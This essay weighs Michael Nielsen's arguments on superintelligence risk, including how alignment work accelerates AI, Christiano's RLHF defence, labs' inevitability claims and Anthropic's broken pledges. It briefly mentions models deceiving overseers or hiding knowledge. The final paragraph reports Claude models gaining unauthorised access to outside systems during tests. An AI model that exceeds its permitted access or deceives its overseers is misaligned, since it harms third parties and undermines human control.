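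Nielsen adds that people may build means of mass destruction without wanting to use them. Rival states have spent heavily on them to deter each other. He also thinks that easy mass destruction would do terrible harm even if civilisation survived, because governments would respond with surveillance and repression, which in his optimistic scenario resemble Stalin's Gulag or something worse.

The hope that guardrails will work depends on how firmly AI companies can make their systems refuse, and on whether everyone else who builds an ASI does the same. Recent evidence can test only the remaining hope, that an ASI could not find a recipe.

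### What an ASI could work out by thinking

Nielsen describes three barriers that could keep an ASI from making a discovery, two of which are intellectual difficulty and a lack of resources. Some problems may be too hard even for a superhuman mind, especially those whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find, as mathematical proofs often are. Other discoveries require resources as well as intelligence. The physicists looking for the Higgs boson were very clever, but they still had to build an enormous particle accelerator.

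The barrier that interests Nielsen most is the need for experiment. An ASI with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power might work out that DNA was possible, but it could not deduce that human beings are built with it, because that is an accident of history which somebody has to observe. Much of medicine, psychology and climate science also depends on facts of this kind.

Thought alone can go much further where people already have accurate theories. Nielsen's example is public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Its inventors needed no new observation of nature, because the possibility was already implicit in existing ideas about computation. He expects ASI to find many more such phenomena. But the consequences of an accurate theory can still be hard to work out. As far as he knew in 2023, physicists had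 not derived the equations of flowing water from the quantum theory that describes its molecules.

The mathematics of 2026 suggests that the intellectual barrier is lower than it looked in 2023. In early December, djbinder (2026) reported in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. If human experts find a problem of this type difficult, that is no longer a good reason to think an AI system will fail at it.

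Mathematics is also the most favourable case, since it needs no laboratory and a wrong proof can be caught. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Aaronson says he knows of no direct practical use for the large batch of results OpenAI released that autumn, but he thinks critics who dwell on this misunderstand how mathematics eventually advances science and technology.

The attack on the proposed signature scheme HAWK is closer to what worries Nielsen, because it was a discovery of how to break something. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the company's researchers found it using the model Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, the work took 60 hours, cost about $100,000 and was mostly autonomous. The attack halved the scheme's effective key strength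 by exploiting a flaw that years of expert review had missed. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the next day. The discovery helped defenders because HAWK was not yet protecting anything, but the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December were in cryptography already in use.

Ten times the teenager's budget is still very little for a research project. A recipe for ruin has to be cheap to follow, but finding it could take a much larger budget. Once one well-funded group had found it, that expense would no longer protect anyone.

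Evidence about the experimental barrier is more mixed. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, surpassed human experts by training on public data. It still depended on observation, since experimenters had spent decades collecting those data, but it showed how much can remain undiscovered in existing observations. Yet in February 2026 Nielsen wrote that the protein drugs then on the market were not designed by AI, and that the biologists he spoke to were sharply divided over how soon anyone could design living systems from scratch.

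Designs are also hard to trust without experiments. The American physicists who planned the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had excellent theories and years of data. They expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because an ingredient they had thought inert took part in the reaction. An untested recipe might well fail, but it might also do more damage than its designers predicted.

None of this shows that a recipe for ruin exists, and if none exists, even a system that is superb at searching won't find one. The 2026 results weaken the second hope, most strongly for dangers that someone could work out from accurate theories or existing data.

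### Can defences keep up?

In 2025 Nielsen set out the sceptics' case and picked out the reply he thought best. It holds that new technologies cause smaller problems first, people respond to them, and institutions improve along the way, with ASI to help. He grants that this has worked for thousands of innovations and expects it to go on working for a while. He also gives the sceptics a good example. If someone in 5000 BCE had heard that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, widespread ruin would have seemed the only possible outcome. Instead, people developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers.

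Nielsen replies in the November 2026 note by supposing that ASI makes technology advance 100 times faster while social progress and defences continue at their old pace. He asks readers to imagine that all the technological problems of the twentieth century had arrived in 1901, including the hydrogen bomb, biological weapons, the hole in the ozone layer, acid rain and climate change. The century's benefits would also have arrived that year, but an equally difficult set of problems would have followed in 1902, another in 1903, and so on. He thinks the world would have become extraordinarily unstable and eventually liable to collapse.

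nescio13, the blogger who sympathised with Nielsen's diagnosis, points out that societies did deal with several of these problems at the same time, and did so despite deep political conflict. It helped that a few imperial powers, in which science had high status, could tell other countries what to do. nescio13 concludes that handling many such dangers at once is very hard but possible, given time and leadership, and doubts that the present American government will provide the leadership.

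The history supports nescio13's point about doing several things at once, but each of them took a long time. Scientists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons could damage the ozone layer, and governments agreed the Montreal Protocol thirteen years later, in 1987. At that pace, the people in Nielsen's 1901 scenario would have faced thirteen more centuries' worth of problems by the time they had dealt with the first.

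That result depends on his assumption that defences do not speed up at all, which is probably too pessimistic. If AI made the response ten times faster, the thirteen years would shrink to sixteen months. With technology moving 100 times faster, those sixteen months would still bring about 130 years' worth of new problems, compared with thirteen years' worth in the real case. But many of the dangers on Nielsen's list required mines, factories and large numbers of workers, and an ASI in 1901 would have had to wait for those too. That delay would have given governments some time, but it would not apply to a recipe for ruin, which by definition needs hardly any equipment.

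## Does alignment work speed up dangerous AI?

If societies need time to build defences, anything that brings ASI sooner makes the world less safe. Nielsen thinks much alignment work has this effect. He means practical alignment, which is work on systems in use. Its methods include RLHF and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's way of training a model to follow written principles.

In his 2023 notes, Nielsen described how alignment work speeds up dangerous AI. Alignment methods make a chatbot polite and dependable, so customers like it more, other companies find it easier to build products on it, investors expect larger profits, and governments have less reason to object. The money and talent that follow go into more capable models, so artificial superintelligence arrives sooner.

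Nielsen's example of a chatbot without alignment work is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay quickly learned from users to post racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. He writes that if ChatGPT had behaved the same way, newspapers would still be giving AI only "minor mentions" on their inside pages. He also compares alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that went off at random, so without those controls there would be no nuclear threat.

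The bomb comparison is a little too strong. A bomb that goes off at random is useless, but OpenAI sold developers access to GPT-3 before it offered a version trained with RLHF. Alignment work then brought language models many more customers.

### The false dichotomy

Nielsen argues that most concrete alignment work is also capabilities work. A model that understands what a user wants and does it is both better aligned and more useful. He has met many safety researchers who talk of "moving" people from capabilities work into alignment, as though a project had to be one or the other. He calls this a false dichotomy and thinks it has sometimes led to bad funding decisions.

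OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper supports Nielsen. The researchers used human feedback to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), then asked people to compare its answers with those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. People preferred the answers of the small model, although it was more than 100 times smaller. In their judgment, a method that OpenAI had developed as alignment research improved the answers more than a huge increase in size did.

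But Nielsen says "most", not all, and whether alignment work hastens ASI depends on the kind of work. For example, a test that catches a model deceiving its overseers does not improve the product until somebody uses the result to fix a fault, and it may delay a release.

### Days, weeks or months

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023), one of the pioneers of RLHF, defended his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He argued that RLHF was not yet important to AI companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years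 is about four days. He added these estimates long after publishing the essay, partly in response to comments by Nielsen.

Christiano also doubted that delay would have helped much. He argued that if developers had left their models hard to use, people would have kept underestimating them, and progress would have been more abrupt once they noticed. He expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems close to being dangerous, so an extra year now is worth less than one then. He compared avoiding RLHF to lobbying against improvements in the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones.

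On the benefits, he argued that researchers had to make the basic method work before they could study how it fails. More ambitious schemes, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use many of the same ingredients. But he conceded in the comments that most of this follow-up work had not gone well with GPT-3-sized models, and that he had misjudged the size it needed by about two orders of magnitude. This concession damages his argument, because if the follow-up work had to wait for bigger models, RLHF could have waited too.

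Much of the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* was about ChatGPT. UBS analysts estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. One commenter believed that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and so deserved most of the credit. This commenter estimated that ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI and guessed that it had brought AGI forward by 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano replied that ChatGPT was also easier to access, came as a conversation rather than a developer's tool, and ran on a stronger underlying model. He thought that not releasing it would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

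Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, then seemed to provide a test. The same commenter, guessing as an outsider, believed that Microsoft had trained Sydney by imitation instead of RLHF, and judged the result "economically unviable". Another reader answered that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. The InstructGPT experiment does not settle the disagreement, because its most famous comparison is with an untuned model, while Christiano claims that other kinds of tuning would have done nearly as well.

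There seems to be no later estimate of how much alignment work alone has sped up or delayed dangerous AI. Nielsen's November 2026 figure of 15 to 20 years is for all the unexpected money that went into AI, and even 16 weeks is only about 2% of 15 years. ChatGPT's share could be much larger if it set off investment that would otherwise have come years later, but nobody could measure that in early 2023. The evidence supports Nielsen's view that practical alignment work speeds up AI, but does not yet support his description of it as "extremely accelerationist".

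### The alignment dilemma

Nielsen also objects that guardrails are unstable, because people with different ideas of what is safe can reuse a company's methods to build systems without guardrails. Alignment would therefore have to succeed for every ASI anyone ever builds, which seems to him to require all-seeing surveillance.

These two claims led him to what he calls the alignment dilemma. Somebody who takes existential risk seriously can do practical alignment work because they think humanity has no other chance of building safe systems. Or they can refuse because they think the work hastens an almost certainly bad outcome while improving the odds only a tiny amount, if at all. In 2023 Nielsen was "genuinely torn" between these positions.

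Nielsen saw a drawback in refusing to do alignment work. Researchers who work on real systems get clear evidence of success and failure, and he thought it was easier to fool oneself in the abstract philosophising common in early work on ASI risk. He also regretted that the dilemma divides people who ought to be natural collaborators, over an event that may never happen.

### Advice for the next recruit

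By 2025 Nielsen had mostly made up his mind. In the postscript to his talk that year, he calls alignment a subsidiary goal and compares it to arm strength in swimming. An Olympic hopeful with weak arms needs to strengthen them, but a swimmer who works on nothing else will end up with a poor stroke. Similarly, keeping control of ASI may be necessary for making it safe, but people who treat control as the whole task can hurt their chances of making it safe.

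Nielsen came to describe most technical alignment work as market-supplied safety, which companies provide because customers, investors and governments reward it. In *Which Future?* he adds a feedback loop in which alignment specialists help speed up the adoption of AI, and the growing companies then train many more specialists, who often believe that loss of control is the main threat.

Nielsen concludes from this that someone choosing a career can do more good outside profitable safety work, since companies will always find people to do it. The alternatives include governance, new institutions, defensive technology, and efforts to pause or slow AI. His test is whether the work makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity in the rest of society. He admits that he struggles to apply this test, because even defensive work will depend more and more on AI and so draw the people doing it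 closer to the companies.

Nielsen wrote that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic had probably increased the chance of human extinction or something about as bad. He added that he had "never so desperately hoped" to be totally wrong.

The advice to work on something else is better supported than the accusation that the average alignment employee hastens ASI. If companies can always find someone to do alignment work, a researcher who turns down the job hardly slows them, because they hire the next candidate. A replaceable researcher who takes the job therefore does little harm, but also little good.

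A commenter used similar reasoning to argue that Christiano's work was neutral if others would have developed RLHF anyway and harmful if they would not. Christiano replied that doing something sooner or differently still has effects, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. Both replies are reasonable, but they imply that a pioneer like Christiano bears more responsibility, for both harm and good, than the thousandth recruit.

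### Who pays for safety

Nielsen thinks markets supply safety well when a failure hurts customers quickly and visibly. His best example is aviation, where deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years. Markets do badly when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on third parties, as with polluted rivers. He expects many of ASI's harms to be similarly slow to appear and hard to blame on any one company.

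nescio13 objects to the contrast itself, because a lot of market-supplied safety exists only because legal, technical and political institutions have learned to make those who can prevent a harm pay for it. Airlines are a good example. Somebody has to certify the aircraft, investigate the crashes and write the improvements into law, and each of these is a different institutional task.

This objection supports Nielsen's advice but weakens his categories. If a legislature made AI companies liable for more of the damage their models do, they would have a commercial reason to provide safety they now neglect. People who work on such laws are doing what Nielsen recommends. But liability has a limit, because no company could compensate anyone for the damage from a recipe for ruin.

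The market did not force every company to adopt the same guardrails. Tay's failure gave OpenAI and Anthropic an incentive to suppress offensive behaviour, but in a footnote Nielsen calls Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, a partial exception. Grok's makers also use RLHF and content filters, though they tune them differently. Nielsen suggests that Musk may be seeking users who think of themselves as edgier, or may be willing to lose money to change social norms.

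### If alignment is the goal after all

Byrnes's objection, that alignment is the goal if a single ASI comes to dominate, also applies to this career advice. Nielsen replies that alignment is likely to be well supplied anyway, so one more person would add little. He thinks alignment work has probably both sped up the arrival of any dominant ASI and made one less likely, and he calls the issue "genuinely very complicated".

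The claim that markets supply alignment well is doubtful for more advanced systems. Customers can tell whether a chatbot insults them, but not whether a far more capable system would stay obedient once it no longer had to. Such a failure could stay hidden for years and then harm everybody, and Nielsen himself says markets undersupply protection against harms of this kind. Christiano similarly does not think that improving RLHF automatically counts as alignment, and he is keener on studying cases where a model seems to know something it is not telling its users. Someone could accept everything Nielsen says about markets and still choose to do that work, preferably outside the companies.

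One reader of the 2025 talk objected that an ASI could be aligned to a principle such as not developing technologies that human institutions cannot keep up with. This reader argued that people have often foreseen such dangers early. For example, physicists conceived of a nuclear chain reaction before they discovered fission, and biologists are already warning about mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Another reader thought that governance and better defences could only buy time, but that an aligned ASI might be a lasting solution.

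Both proposals would answer Nielsen's deeper worry, because an ASI of this kind would protect the world from dangerous discoveries, not just refuse to help make them. But it would also have to stop everyone else's ASI from making them. Nielsen thinks other parties will build their own systems unless one organisation rises to "totalitarian dominance", and few people who want aligned AI want that.

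### Cutting 10% to 9%

In the note that replaced his textbook, Nielsen extends the charge against alignment researchers to everyone who builds frontier AI. Many of them believe AI may cause a catastrophe, so he asks why they help build it. He quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has written that if one company does not build the technology, others "will do so nearly as fast", and that abstaining may leave it to authoritarian powers. He also quotes Anthropic's founding rationale that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

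Nielsen restates this argument with numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills all of the roughly eight billion people alive. Anyone who helps to build it then seems to be contributing to 800 million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability). But suppose somebody will build it whatever you do, and your taking part cuts the chance to 9%. Expected deaths then fall to 720 million, so you have saved 80 million lives in expectation.

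Nielsen finds the argument "horrific" but grants it "a certain surface plausibility". He says it depends on whether the work actually reduces the risk. Good intentions don't show that it does, and neither does a job in technical alignment, because alignment work may speed up the race. His test is whether the available evidence would convince an independent jury representing humanity, and he thinks all or almost all the people now working on frontier AI would fail it.

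The calculation leaves out any effect on timing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful lab cuts the risk from 10% to 9%, but its competition brings ASI a year sooner and the lost year of preparation adds two percentage points. The risk is then 11%, and the lab has added 80 million expected deaths instead of preventing that many. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger. By saying "nearly as fast", Amodei concedes that a company's participation speeds things up somewhat.

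Credit for saving the 80 million lives, if it belonged to anyone, would also belong to a whole lab. Divided equally among 5,000 employees, that is 16,000 lives saved per person. This would still justify taking almost any job, but if the work had the opposite effect, each person's share would be 16,000 lives lost.

Nielsen is right to put the burden of proof on the labs. He accepts that wingsuit jumpers may risk their own lives, but people who build ASI risk everyone's. Still, his jury would have to judge what would have happened without a particular company, which is very hard. Nielsen would have similar trouble proving that alignment researchers have increased the risk. And if the labs are right that others would build ASI anyway, a verdict against one of them would not eliminate the risk.

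The labs' main premise, that the technology is inevitable, deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Each lab can point to the others as proof, and its own work gives them the same excuse. Nielsen's complaint that all of them have contributed to the race therefore challenges this premise as well as criticizing their conduct.

### The charge of broken promises

Nielsen says the AI labs have a pattern of breaking crucial promises. His main example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for handling more powerful models. According to Nielsen, a 2026 revision dropped a 2023 pledge to pause if the company could not guarantee safety. Winer reports that Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told *TIME* in February that it made little sense for one company to bind itself while its rivals were "blazing ahead".

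Kaplan's reason fits the company's founding rationale, since a careful lab that stops alone may leave frontier development to careless ones. But competition was easy to foresee in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when rivals are not pausing. Anyone who relied on the pledge to protect against a race has reason to feel misled, even though Kaplan defended the change publicly.

As his other example, Nielsen says that Anthropic withheld some of its research in 2023, saying that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It later launched its Claude 3 model as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". That is a real change of direction, though a stated wish is weaker than a promise. Nielsen concludes that people should treat any promise Anthropic makes about the future as "safety theatre", and says that similar criticisms apply to OpenAI. Two reversals on whether to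 hold back in a race are good evidence against relying on a lab to slow down alone, but much weaker evidence about promises that barely affect a lab's ability to compete, such as a promise to report accidents.

According to Winer, Nielsen's evidence includes Anthropic's own reports of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents in July 2026 and a fourth in September, and blamed a setup error that had connected the test environments to the internet. The incidents count against the company's claim to be careful, but the public knows about them because Anthropic disclosed them.
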